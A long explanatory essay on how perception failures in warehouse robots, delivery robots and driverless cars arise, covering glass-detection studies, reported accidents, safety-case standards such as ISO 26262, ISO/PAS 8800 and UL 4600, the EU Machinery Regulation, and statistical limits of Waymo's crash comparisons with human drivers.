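Dark surfaces return less light than pale ones. DGUV lists reflectivity, distance, temperature and ageing parts among the influences that can cause wrong measurements, and says that the manufacturer's margins cover them all in combination. A correctly configured scanner therefore has less trouble with a dark surface than with a pane of glass, which it cannot detect whatever the margin.

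In *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots*, Hopkins, Murali and colleagues (2025) measured how much the view behind a glass pane affects detection. They combined a depth camera with an ultrasonic sensor, which works on glass because glass reflects sound. They then carried a small drone towards a pane by hand, either head-on or at a five-degree angle. The table shows the detection rate.

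| Approach | Nothing behind the glass | Objects behind the glass |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 96% | 80% |
| Five degrees off | 83% | 41% |

When the robot approached at an angle, objects behind the glass halved the detection rate. The ultrasonic sensor helped only in the head-on approach. Switching it off there lowered the rate with objects behind the glass from 80% to 66%, but the rate at an angle was 41% with or without it. A robot driving along a glass partition is at a far steeper angle than five degrees.

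A robot can also use a glass pane's surroundings to help detect it. In *GlassGuard*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a trained network to find glass in camera images and lidar to locate the frames around it. Their software adds the pane to the map, keeps it there after the robot turns away, and removes it if later readings show walkable floor in the same place. They tested the system over 2.1 km of driving in nine scenes, with the map divided into one-metre cubes.

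With a panoramic camera, it mapped 85% of the glass at some point. With an ordinary camera, it mapped 82%, compared with 61% and 44% for two earlier methods. It also marked much less free space as blocked, with about 17 false cubes in the map at any moment, compared with 85 and 290 for the earlier methods.

Within two metres of the robot, the method with 290 false cubes mapped 98% of the glass, compared with 84% for GlassGuard with the same camera view. It did this by filling so much of the map with false walls that the planner sometimes had little room to route the robot. Guo and colleagues did not measure how many collisions their system would prevent, and some glass never appeared on the map, so a robot that uses such a system still needs a backup.

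Two delivery robots in Chicago showed the danger in March 2026, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). On 22 March, a robot owned by Serve Robotics drove through the glass of a bus shelter. The company's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors had failed at once. He probably meant that they failed to detect the glass, since he also said it was hard to see in the robot's video, and that would make the crash a recognition fault.

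Kashani described the sensors as layers that usually catch each other's failures. If three sensors each miss a glass pane 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it once in a thousand attempts. But if clean glass and flat light make all three fail together, they may all miss it as often as a single sensor would.

Two days later, a Coco Robotics robot hit another shelter. The company said that dim light had made the glass hard to detect and that a remote operator had chosen to steer through the shelter. Coco has since told operators never to steer through shelters, even when the way looks clear. Serve changed its software to slow the robots near bus shelters. Both remedies use the location as context, so they can work even when the sensors miss the glass.

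### The worker in South Korea

On 7 November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, crushed a man who worked for a company that installs such machines. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reported that the robot mistook him for a box while he was checking its sensor.

A police official rejected that description in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). The robot's sensors identify boxes, and security footage indicated that the man had moved near it while holding a box, which probably triggered it. Another officer described the robot as a simple machine that moves boxes onto pallets and does not use advanced AI.

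If this account is right, the sensor correctly detected a box, so a more accurate box sensor would have made no difference. The machine's response was wrong because a man was holding the box, as with the car that brakes for a cone on a lorry. This is closer to an interpretation fault than a recognition fault, although nothing in the reports suggests that the machine could detect people.

The robot worked at a fixed position, so the usual protection would be to keep people out of its reach or cut the power during inspections. The Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* reports that, on early evidence, police thought human error more likely than a problem with the machine. That does not establish whether the plant had made such an error easy to make.

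### The bear repellent and the Ocado fire

On 5 December 2018, an automated machine accidentally punctured a can of bear repellent at an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, according to an official investigation reported in *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray* (Youn, 2018). Twenty-four workers went to hospital, one of them in a critical condition, and medics treated another 30 at the site.

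According to local media cited in a news report in the AI Incident Database, the can of bear repellent had first fallen off a shelf. If a robot then drove over it, its sensors may have missed a small object on the floor, or it may have had no sensor for such objects. But a gripper or conveyor could also have crushed the can. Fox Business' *Amazon bear repellent accident this week wasn't its first* reports that Amazon declined to explain how the damage happened, so there is not enough public evidence to classify the incident.

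The accident shows a limit of layout as a safety measure. Floor markers and fixed routes rely on goods staying on their shelves. A fence can keep people away from a robot but cannot hold back fumes, which in this case spread through one wing of the warehouse's third floor. An owner may therefore need to store pressurised cans away from the robots, however good the robots' perception is.

The fire at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London, on 16 July 2021 may have had nothing to do with perception. The company said that three robots had collided (Bateman, 2021, *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*). In Logistics Manager, it said only that the collision "appears to have" caused the incident. London Fire Brigade's *Fire at commercial property* (2021) records that around 800 staff left the building and that nobody reported an injury. The brigade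 was still investigating the cause the day after the fire.

Ocado's robots run on a grid above the stored groceries. They do not need to recognise each other if central software keeps them in separate squares. A collision could then result from a scheduling error, a lost radio message, a worn wheel or a robot that stopped in the wrong place. Why a collision led to a fire has more to do with batteries and materials than with sensors. CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service* reports that an electrical fault led to the loss of another Ocado warehouse in 2019.

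### Learned picking

A robot that picks individual items works in a less controlled context than one that carries shelves. The camera and lighting may be fixed, but the contents of each bin are different. A depth camera may see through a clear bottle, as it may through a glass wall, and measure the bottom of the bin instead, which sends the gripper too deep. A soft bag can change shape as soon as the gripper touches it. A box that is safe to lift from the top of a pile may bring the pile down if it is lifted from the bottom, although it looks the same in both places.

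Similar errors occur when robots lift pallets. *Learning-Based Vision Systems for Semi-Autonomous Forklift Operation in Industrial Warehouse Environments* (2025) describes a detector trained to find the holes in a pallet where the forks go. From a distance, it sometimes misidentified dark shelves and rectangular shadows as holes. Glare, poor light and partly hidden pallets caused further errors.

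The surroundings contribute to these recognition faults. A pallet hole looks like little more than a dark rectangle, and only the pallet around it distinguishes it from a shadow. The system also processed each image separately. A tracker could compare several images as the truck approached and check that the hole stayed in the same place on the pallet, as a real one should. A person supervises this forklift and can correct a wrong detection, but a fully automatic truck would need another check before it drove its forks forward.

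The forklift results come from a prototype, so they do not show how often commercial machines fail. A single success rate from a working picking station would not show this either.

Suppose a station succeeds with 99.9% of ordinary items but only 80% of transparent ones, and transparent items make up 5% of its work. Its overall success rate is 98.9%, which looks good. At 600 picks an hour, though, it fails between six and seven times an hour, and six of those failures involve transparent items. If the owner then adds bottled drinks and transparent items rise to 20% of the work, the success rate drops to 95.9% with no change to the robot.

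A useful report would include the success rate for each type of item, how often a person stepped in, and whether the station sent its most difficult goods to human pickers before counting. An operator can legitimately send clear bottles to people, but the success rate then applies only to the remaining goods.

### What injury records leave out

Injury figures are even less informative about perception. Asia Business Daily reports that about 95% of robot injuries occur in manufacturing, but that may only be because factories have most of the robots. Comparing the risk in factories and warehouses would require injury rates per robot or per hour worked near one, and comparing fixed arms with mobile robots would require separate counts for each.

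Accident reports usually describe the injury and the machine's movement. CBS News mentions two other cases in South Korea. A robot crushed a worker to death at a milk factory in 2022, and another robot seriously injured a worker at a car parts factory in March 2023. CBS News does not say what either robot's sensors had detected. NIST does identify a general kind of failure, referring to published reports of accidents in which guided vehicles' sensors did not detect nearby workers.

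The equipment may not record why a robot hit someone. A safety scanner's main output is a signal to run or to stop. If the log shows a clear field, the person may have been above or below the scan plane or behind glass, or the installer may have drawn the field in the wrong place. If the log shows a stop signal, the scanner detected something, but the field may have been too short for the robot to stop in time with its load.

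To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the scanner's distance measurements, the field in use, the robot's speed and load, and preferably a camera image. If the robot used a learned detector, the investigator would also need the detector's list of objects and their scores. A company that keeps only the stop signal and the injury form cannot recover the other data afterwards.

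## How learned perception changes the safety case

Before running a robot near people, many companies write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) divides a safety case into claims about the system, evidence such as analyses and test results, and the reasoning that links the two. Engineers split each claim into narrower ones until they have evidence that directly supports each. The argument is usually inductive, meaning the evidence makes the conclusion more likely but does not prove it.

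Engineers developed the usual form of this argument for machines whose behaviour people had written down in advance. Only parts of it still work for a machine with a learned detector.

### The argument for a laser scanner

For the safety scanner on a warehouse robot, the conventional argument has four steps:

1. Engineers list the hazards. For example, the robot could drive into a person.
2. They specify a safety function for each hazard, such as "if an object at least 70 mm wide enters the protective field, send a stop signal within 0.1 seconds".
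3. They show that the software meets the specification. Reviewers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and testers put rods of different widths just inside and just outside the field.
4. They put a limit on random hardware faults, such as a worn-out laser or a stuck relay, using failure rates for each component.

Suppose the fourth step gives one dangerous fault in 10 million hours of operation. If 200 robots each work 5,000 hours a year, the fleet runs for a million hours a year and has one such fault about every ten years. A fault injures someone only if a person is in the way before anybody notices the fault.

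This argument is fairly simple because the requirement concerns only an object's width and position, which engineers can measure, and not whether it is a person. The scanner has blind spots, such as glass and anything above its scanning plane, but engineers can describe them in advance and the warehouse owner can plan around them.

### Replacing the requirement with "detect every person"

Now suppose the owner wants the robot to drive past harmless objects and stop only for people. The robot gets a camera and a learned detector, and the new requirement is "detect every person". The list of hazards hardly changes, and the hardware calculation still works because a camera or processor can wear out like any other part. The hard parts are specifying the function and showing that the software performs it.

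Nobody can write a complete specification of what a person looks like to a camera. A worker may be kneeling, carrying a box that hides her face and chest, or reaching round a rack with only her hand visible. Engineers can add a rule for each case they think of, but they cannot show that the list is complete. In practice, the labelled training images serve as the specification, but they do not define the right answer for a scene unlike any of them.

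No detector can find every person, so engineers specify a detection rate instead. That rate depends on which people they count. A detector that finds 99.9% of people walking along aisles may find far fewer of those kneeling at low shelves.

The training data determine the detector's behaviour, so two detectors running identical code can respond differently to the same image if they were trained on different pictures. If engineers add pictures of kneeling workers and retrain the network, its responses to standing workers may change too, so the engineers have to repeat the earlier tests.

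Reviewing the code does not help much either. The program that runs a network multiplies and adds millions of stored numbers. A reviewer can check that it does this arithmetic correctly, but the same program would run a good detector or a bad one. No line of the code contains the rule for recognising a kneeling person, so a reviewer cannot find a mistake in that rule by reading the code.

Finally, the robot can hit someone when nothing has broken. If the detector misses a worker in front of a pile of orange netting, the camera, the processor and the code may all be working as designed. Suppose each of the 200 robots meets 20 people a day and the detector misses one in 1,000. The fleet then misses four people a day, although it has a dangerous hardware fault only once in ten years. Most of these people will step aside or be out of the robot's path, but the hardware calculation leaves out all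 the misses.

### What each standard adds

Car makers deal with broken parts and programming errors under ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics. Engineers use it to rate a hazard by scoring its severity (1 to 3), how often the car is in the relevant situation (1 to 4), and how hard it is for someone to avoid the harm (1 to 3) (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*).

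A table converts these scores into a rating that depends only on their sum. A total of 10 gives the strictest rating, D, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary quality control is enough. A fault that makes a driverless car hit a pedestrian could score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault in the system, either from weaknesses in its design or performance or from misuse that the maker could have foreseen. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns such a weakness into hazardous behaviour. In the night-time braking tests, for example, two cars never slowed for a dummy wearing reflective strips. The strips were the triggering condition, whatever the underlying weakness was.

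Engineers using ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, reduce the risk from them, and compare the remaining risk with a limit they have chosen. They may require the system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, or the risk to be as low as is reasonably practicable. Abbaspour and colleagues also give the example of no more than one undesired event per million kilometres. A fleet that drove a million kilometres a day could have one event every day within this limit, so whether the limit is acceptable depends on how serious the events are.

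ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO produces faster than a full standard. According to its introduction, uses of AI in cars are too varied, and the technology is changing too quickly, for one set of detailed requirements to suit every project. The document therefore concentrates on how a company can build a safety argument for its own system. It covers how to choose and check training data, analyse gaps in the data, test the system, collect data from cars in use, and approve a retrained network.

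UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, covers the whole safety case. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) describes the standard's scope as the vehicle, the infrastructure and the company's processes, including its safety culture. The paper pairs UL 4600 with ISO 5083, which covers the design and testing of automated driving systems.

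The table shows how the four standards could apply to the same event, in which a car hits a pedestrian it has not detected. The findings are invented.

| Standard | Question for the engineers | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Did a part or a program fail? | A loose cable cut off the camera |
| ISO 21448 | What exposed a weakness in a working system? | Reflective strips on the pedestrian's clothes |
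| ISO/PAS 8800 | What in the data or training left the weakness there? | Few training images showed such clothes at night |
| UL 4600 | Which claim in the safety case was wrong? | "The training images represent the people the car will meet" |

### An argument for a pedestrian detector

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to a camera detector for road signs. Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote the example for the British standards body BSI. Engineers can follow the same steps for detecting pedestrians, although people move, and they vary more than stop signs do.

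Hawkins starts with the number of missed stop signs that would be acceptable in 1,000 miles of driving. Dividing this by the number of signs the car would pass gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The engineers then work out how many images of a sign the software needs and how far away the car must be when it detects the sign. The detector must therefore find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it. A car travelling at about 20 metres per second (45 mph) can stop within 80 metres if it takes half a second to react and then brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared.

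Another requirement limits false alarms, apparently to 1% of images. At ten images a second, that would still allow one false stop-sign detection every ten seconds on average, so the rest of the software must wait for several detections before braking.

A detector can meet a limit on the share of images in which it misses a pedestrian and still never detect some pedestrians. Suppose a car passes 1,000 pedestrians and takes 20 images of each. A detector that fails in 5% of the images, or 1,000 of them, could miss each pedestrian once, which would hardly matter, or miss 50 pedestrians in all 20 images. Because the same surroundings often cause repeated misses, engineers also need a limit on the share of pedestrians whom the detector misses for too long.

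Hawkins then turns the requirements into a target for the network, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score is the mean of the average precision values for each type of object. The network must reach it in specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage to the sign, and objects in the way. The training data must be relevant to the car's surroundings, accurately labelled, balanced between types of sign, and complete, with examples of every viable combination of conditions.

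For pedestrians, the top claim might be "the detector finds pedestrians early enough for the car to stop, wherever the car may drive". The table divides it into five narrower claims.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A. The requirement is strict enough | Calculations of braking distance and of how often the car meets pedestrians |
| B. The images represent the operating domain | Counts of images for each combination of conditions |
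| C. The chosen network meets the requirement | Results on images kept out of training |
| D. It also meets the requirement on an independent test | Results on images chosen by people who did not develop the network |
| E. The company will notice if any of this changes | Data from cars in use |

Claim D can provide strong evidence about the conditions that the engineers thought of. In Hawkins's example, the separate test includes difficult combinations, such as fog with poor light and a partly hidden sign. Another test adds increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images, and the chosen network stays above 0.90 up to half the maximum amount.

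### Where unusual surroundings defeat the argument

Claim B is the weak point. Hawkins's example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of daylight, obstruction and damage, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The data set has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, or about 1,200 per type, so it cannot contain even one image of each type in every combination. Some combinations cannot occur, and Hawkins makes up for a shortage of heavy-rain images with artificial ones, but a short list of conditions can still produce more combinations than a large data set covers.

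The list also omits surroundings. The example uses images from Germany for a car that will drive on British roads. The engineers remove signs that Britain does not use, but none of the five data requirements covers the streets, buildings or vegetation behind the remaining signs. This may matter little for stop signs, which are nearly always beside a road, but pedestrians can be almost anywhere. Adding 20 types of place to the list would increase the number of combinations to 34,560.

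A set of pedestrian images could therefore meet requirements like these without including anyone standing on a motorway. Claims C and D might not expose the gap, because the developers and the independent testers may work from the same list of conditions. Even if the car's operating domain included motorways, the records would still show an image for every condition on the list.

A high average detection rate can also hide poor performance in unusual contexts. Suppose 98% of pedestrian images show people in ordinary places, where the detector finds 96% of them. The other 2% show people in unusual places, where it finds only 50%. The overall detection rate is 0.98 × 96% + 0.02 × 50% = 95.1%, which meets the 95% requirement.

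Engineers can make claim B more specific by adding the type of place to the list of conditions and reporting the detection rate for each. They can also test the claim before the car goes into service by putting the same people in front of different backgrounds. If the car's detector did as badly on new backgrounds as the detectors that Zlotnikov and colleagues tested, that would be strong evidence against claim B.

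Engineers could instead narrow the claim to pedestrians on pavements, at crossings and on city streets. The safety case would then need another argument for people on motorways. That argument might rely on lidar to detect any solid object in the lane.

### Two sensors and a shared cause

Safety cases often rely on two separate detection systems in case one fails. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters.

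Now suppose a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both. If p is the chance that one channel misses a person and β is the share of misses with a common cause, the chance that both miss is:

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one in 10,000. The shared causes account for more than 99% of the joint misses. The table gives the result for other values of β.

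| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

Adding a third channel would not help if the same causes affected it too. With β = 0.1, all three channels would still miss about one person in 10,000. Halving each channel's miss rate would roughly halve the joint rate, but reducing the shared portion from 10% to 1% would cut it by a factor of about nine.

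A camera network and a lidar network can fail together even though they use different physical signals. A van may hide a pedestrian from both sensors. Less obviously, both networks may miss a person standing on a motorway if engineers trained them on recordings from the same places, with few examples of this.

The channels can fail together even if they don't fail for exactly the same reason. Suppose each misses one person in 10,000 in ordinary places but 9% of people in unusual ones, and 1% of encounters happen in unusual places. Each channel then misses about one person in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses are independent within each type of place, both miss the same person about once in 12,000 encounters, because both do badly in the same places. In the unusual places, both miss about one person in 120.

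The calculation also assumes that the car brakes when either channel reports a person, so it brakes for the false alarms of both. Requiring the channels to agree would reduce false alarms, but the car would then miss a person whenever either channel does, or about one in 500 times, which is almost twice as often as with a single channel.

A safety case should therefore include a measured joint miss rate as well as the rate for each channel. For each type of place, engineers can count how often the second channel also misses when the first does. Joint misses are rare, so showing that they are rare enough takes a lot of data.

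### Components rated as not safety-relevant

ISO 26262 adds no safety requirements for a component with a QM rating, so engineers spend less effort on it. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue that this is a mistake for AI components, because a component can cause harm without a fault.

One example is a driver-assistance feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. The car is on an ordinary road close to a motorway, and the software wrongly places it on the motorway and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car follows a bad path, leaves its lane and hits something. This is a case of perceptual aliasing, because the two roads look similar and are only metres apart.

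The researchers scored this hazard 2 each for severity, frequency and difficulty of control. The total is 6, so the rating is QM. Their reason is that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is allowed. But a driver may not know exactly where that is, and the software has just indicated that the feature is available.

According to the researchers, ISO 21448 requires engineers to examine the remaining risk whenever the scores for severity and difficulty of control are both above zero. How often the situation occurs does not affect this first decision. Rarity can therefore lower an unusual context's rating under ISO 26262 without removing the need for further analysis.

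Abbaspour and colleagues then derive detailed requirements for the software that decides which road the car is on. The software must combine GPS, camera and radar, and its accuracy may vary by no more than 2% between types of area. If its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must warn the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds.

Learned perception software is hard to specify consistently. One requirement, for example, is that the software be correct at least 99% of the time and make no more than one mistake in ten hours. At five decisions a second, ten hours contain 180,000 decisions, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 mistakes. The two figures agree only if a "mistake" means a long run of wrong decisions, but the requirement does not define the term.

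The example shows that a QM component can be dangerous, but not how often QM components are. The researchers constructed the scenario and assumed, for discussion, that its remaining risk was too high. Fully analyzing every AI component that could affect safety may also leave engineers less time for the most dangerous ones. Engineers would reduce this problem by briefly checking every component first, then fully analyzing only those with a plausible route to harm.

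The argument applies most directly to driver assistance, where a low rating often depends on the driver stepping in. In a car with no driver, the difficulty of control would rise to 3, the total to 7 and the rating to A. But driverless cars also have features that may look harmless on their own. For example, Waymo's feature for keeping out of the way of buses contributed to cars driving past stopped school buses. Waymo has not published how it rated that feature.

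### The rules for machinery

The standards above cover road vehicles. For industrial equipment in general, including warehouse robots, the main guidance on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. According to ISO, the report classifies uses of AI by the task the AI performs and by how well existing safety standards suit the technology. In Class I, the existing standards are enough. Technical reports don't set requirements. ISO and its partner body, the IEC, began a follow-up, TS 22440, to add them.

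The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers warehouse robots but excludes ordinary motor vehicles. It applies from 20 January 2027, as the Northern Ireland Assembly confirmed after the latest amendment. There is no transition period, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG.

Manufacturers can assess the safety of many machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an independent body to assess six categories. One is safety components that rely on machine learning to protect people and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". According to Gowling WLG, another covers machines with such systems built in. The distinction matters because something counts as a safety component under the regulation only if a company sells it separately.

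It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a detector that stops learning before it leaves the factory. The regulation's main list of definitions does not include the term. Intertek, a testing company, argues in *Self evolving behaviour in machinery* that a network with fixed weights may still qualify if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Gowling WLG goes further and expects compulsory certification for any machine that uses machine learning for a safety function. On a narrower reading, a fixed detector falls outside the category because it does not evolve, although it can miss people just as easily as one that keeps learning.

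The European Commission is preparing a guide that should help, though it will not be legally binding. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an account of the work by the software company IBF Solutions, reports that experts approved four chapters on 5 November 2026. None covers learned safety functions, and the editors' October report indicated that they had not yet fully agreed on the draft for that subject.

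For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the regulation includes these requirements:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and the space in which it may move.
- Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that the data remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

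The recording rule could provide evidence that is often missing after warehouse accidents, such as what the detector reported before the robot hit someone. But the regulation limits these records to proving compliance when a national authority asks, and it does not give an injured worker a right to see them.

The European Union amended these rules in July 2026. Machinery had been subject to the AI Act's full requirements for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as data quality and human oversight. Under the amendment, those requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must add equivalent ones to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for AI, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

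Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the change. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking system misses a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The truck kept no record, so nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the network was at fault. The article argues that manufacturers will have no equivalent AI-specific duties until 2028, and that standards cannot replace those duties because they are not law.

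The criticism is partly right. The Machinery Regulation's existing rules on self-evolving behaviour contain much less about training data than the AI Act does. But the same amendment postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in products to 2 August 2028, so machinery would not have had to meet them before then anyway. The larger risk is that the Commission's additions will be late or weaker than the rules they replace.

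The law may also influence robot design. If a certified laser scanner performs the safety function, the manufacturer can treat the learned detector as a navigation aid and avoid the compulsory assessment. Keeping the simple scanner is often good engineering, but a detector with no formal safety role can still put people at risk, for example by sending a robot round a cart with an undetected worker behind it. Abbaspour and colleagues identified the same gap in QM ratings for cars.

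### Testable assumptions or paperwork

Supporters of safety cases argue that writing out each claim lets engineers discover when one is false. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that companies attach to claims and monitor while the system is in use. Wagner and Carlan distinguish these from ordinary evidence. Engineers mostly collect evidence before a review to support a claim, whereas they use indicators to detect that the claim may be wrong. Some indicators count crashes and near misses. Others, such as the rate of perception failures, may reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt.

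A company could record how far away the car was when its pedestrian detector first detected each person, and sort the results by type of place. If the detector first detected too many people on motorways within the car's stopping distance, claim B would be in doubt even if the car had hit nobody. The indicator would leave out people the car never detected, so the company would also need to check a sample of recordings by other means.

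An indicator also needs a limit and an agreed response. Wagner and Carlan suggest that exceeding the limit could lead a company to take its whole fleet out of service while it finds the cause. For example, after Waymo's June 2026 update for closed freeway lanes, eight cars entered closed lanes before the company narrowed its operating domain. If a safety case had claimed that the update was sufficient and set a limit of, say, two entries, the company would have had to act before the eighth entry.

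The opposing worry is that a company may write a safety case for approval and then forget it. Wagner and Carlan themselves warn that an argument that no longer matches the system gives false reassurance. They recommend updating it after every change that affects safety and linking it automatically to the latest test results. Their employer develops safety-case methods with companies in the industry and so has an interest in the approach, but the warning applies to its own product too.

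Practice seems to lag behind this advice. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, a master's thesis (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), drew on twelve interviews with practitioners and researchers, and six more to evaluate its proposals. Some interviewees knew ISO/PAS 8800, but companies largely lacked formal procedures for following it. The thesis also reports that the wider industry tends to check compliance after development is done. Fixing a problem found that late in a learned detector can mean collecting new images, retraining the network and repeating the tests, which gives a team a strong incentive to explain the problem away.

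The sample is small, and the specification was only about 18 months old when the students finished, which may partly explain the lack of procedures. The incentive problem is harder to dismiss, because a company normally writes its own safety case and wants it to succeed. It may therefore choose conditions that its detector handles well and leave out those it handles badly.

An outside reviewer can check whether a claim is testable by asking the company what result would have made it withdraw the claim. For claim B, the answer might be a detection rate below 90% in any type of place where the car may drive. If the company cannot name such a result, the claim is not testable, even if many documents support it.

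## What road miles and test results can establish

A safety case might claim that a driverless car is involved in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers are. The most direct test is to drive the car and count the fatal crashes, but these are so rare that even a dangerous car could go millions of miles without one.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small risk λ of a fatal crash on every mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. If the car has driven n miles with no fatal crash, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that λ is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

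*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the result means a car with a rate above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure. It does not mean that the car has a 95% chance of being below the limit. To calculate that chance, engineers also need an estimate of how likely each rate was before the test, and they may disagree about that.

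*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20%, instead of only setting an upper limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

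The US rate was 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. At that rate, the required distance falls to 252 million miles. Waymo passed that distance in 2026, but the national rate includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo's cars have driven little or not at all.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurers' institute IIHS, makes a closer comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. It covers the cities where Waymo ran driverless cars from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. Human drivers there were in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in about 50 million miles, so the rule of three shows only that their rate is likely below 6 per 100 million. Human drivers would have had a 33% chance of covering the same distance without a fatal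 crash.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. It says this is too few for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes, so it does not report them separately. Its published figures imply about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The table shows what Waymo could conclude if none, some or all of those three were fatal.

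| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

With two or three fatal crashes, the limit would be above the human rate of 2.2. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told The New Republic, in *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, that Waymo would need to drive a billion miles before anyone knew how its fatality rate compared with that of human drivers.

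### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence about them is stronger. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers. Both figures include every injury crash, regardless of who was at fault. The rate of crashes that injured pedestrians was 93% lower.

Waymo's rate comes from about 180 crashes, so chance alone would change it by only about 15% either way. The human figure is less certain. Waymo produces it in several steps:

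1. It takes police records and traffic counts from the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.
2. It counts vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles.
3. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most.
4. It adds injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, using a national estimate that these make up 32% of the total.

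Without the last step, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Location has a larger effect. The human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five areas. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles mainly because the human rates differ. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that crash rates per mile are comparable only if the places and driving conditions match.

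Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with that of all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. This is the right group for estimating how its service changes the number of injuries. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so Waymo cannot calculate their crash rate.

Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than newer ones, from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains little of the difference.

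### Independent checks

In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a defender of Waymo's data concedes that the analysis would be more credible if it came from someone other than Waymo. The IIHS study partly addresses this concern, but it still relies on Waymo's own mileage and crash reports.

Teoh and colleagues read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, rather than estimating how many human crashes go unreported. Only 22% met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

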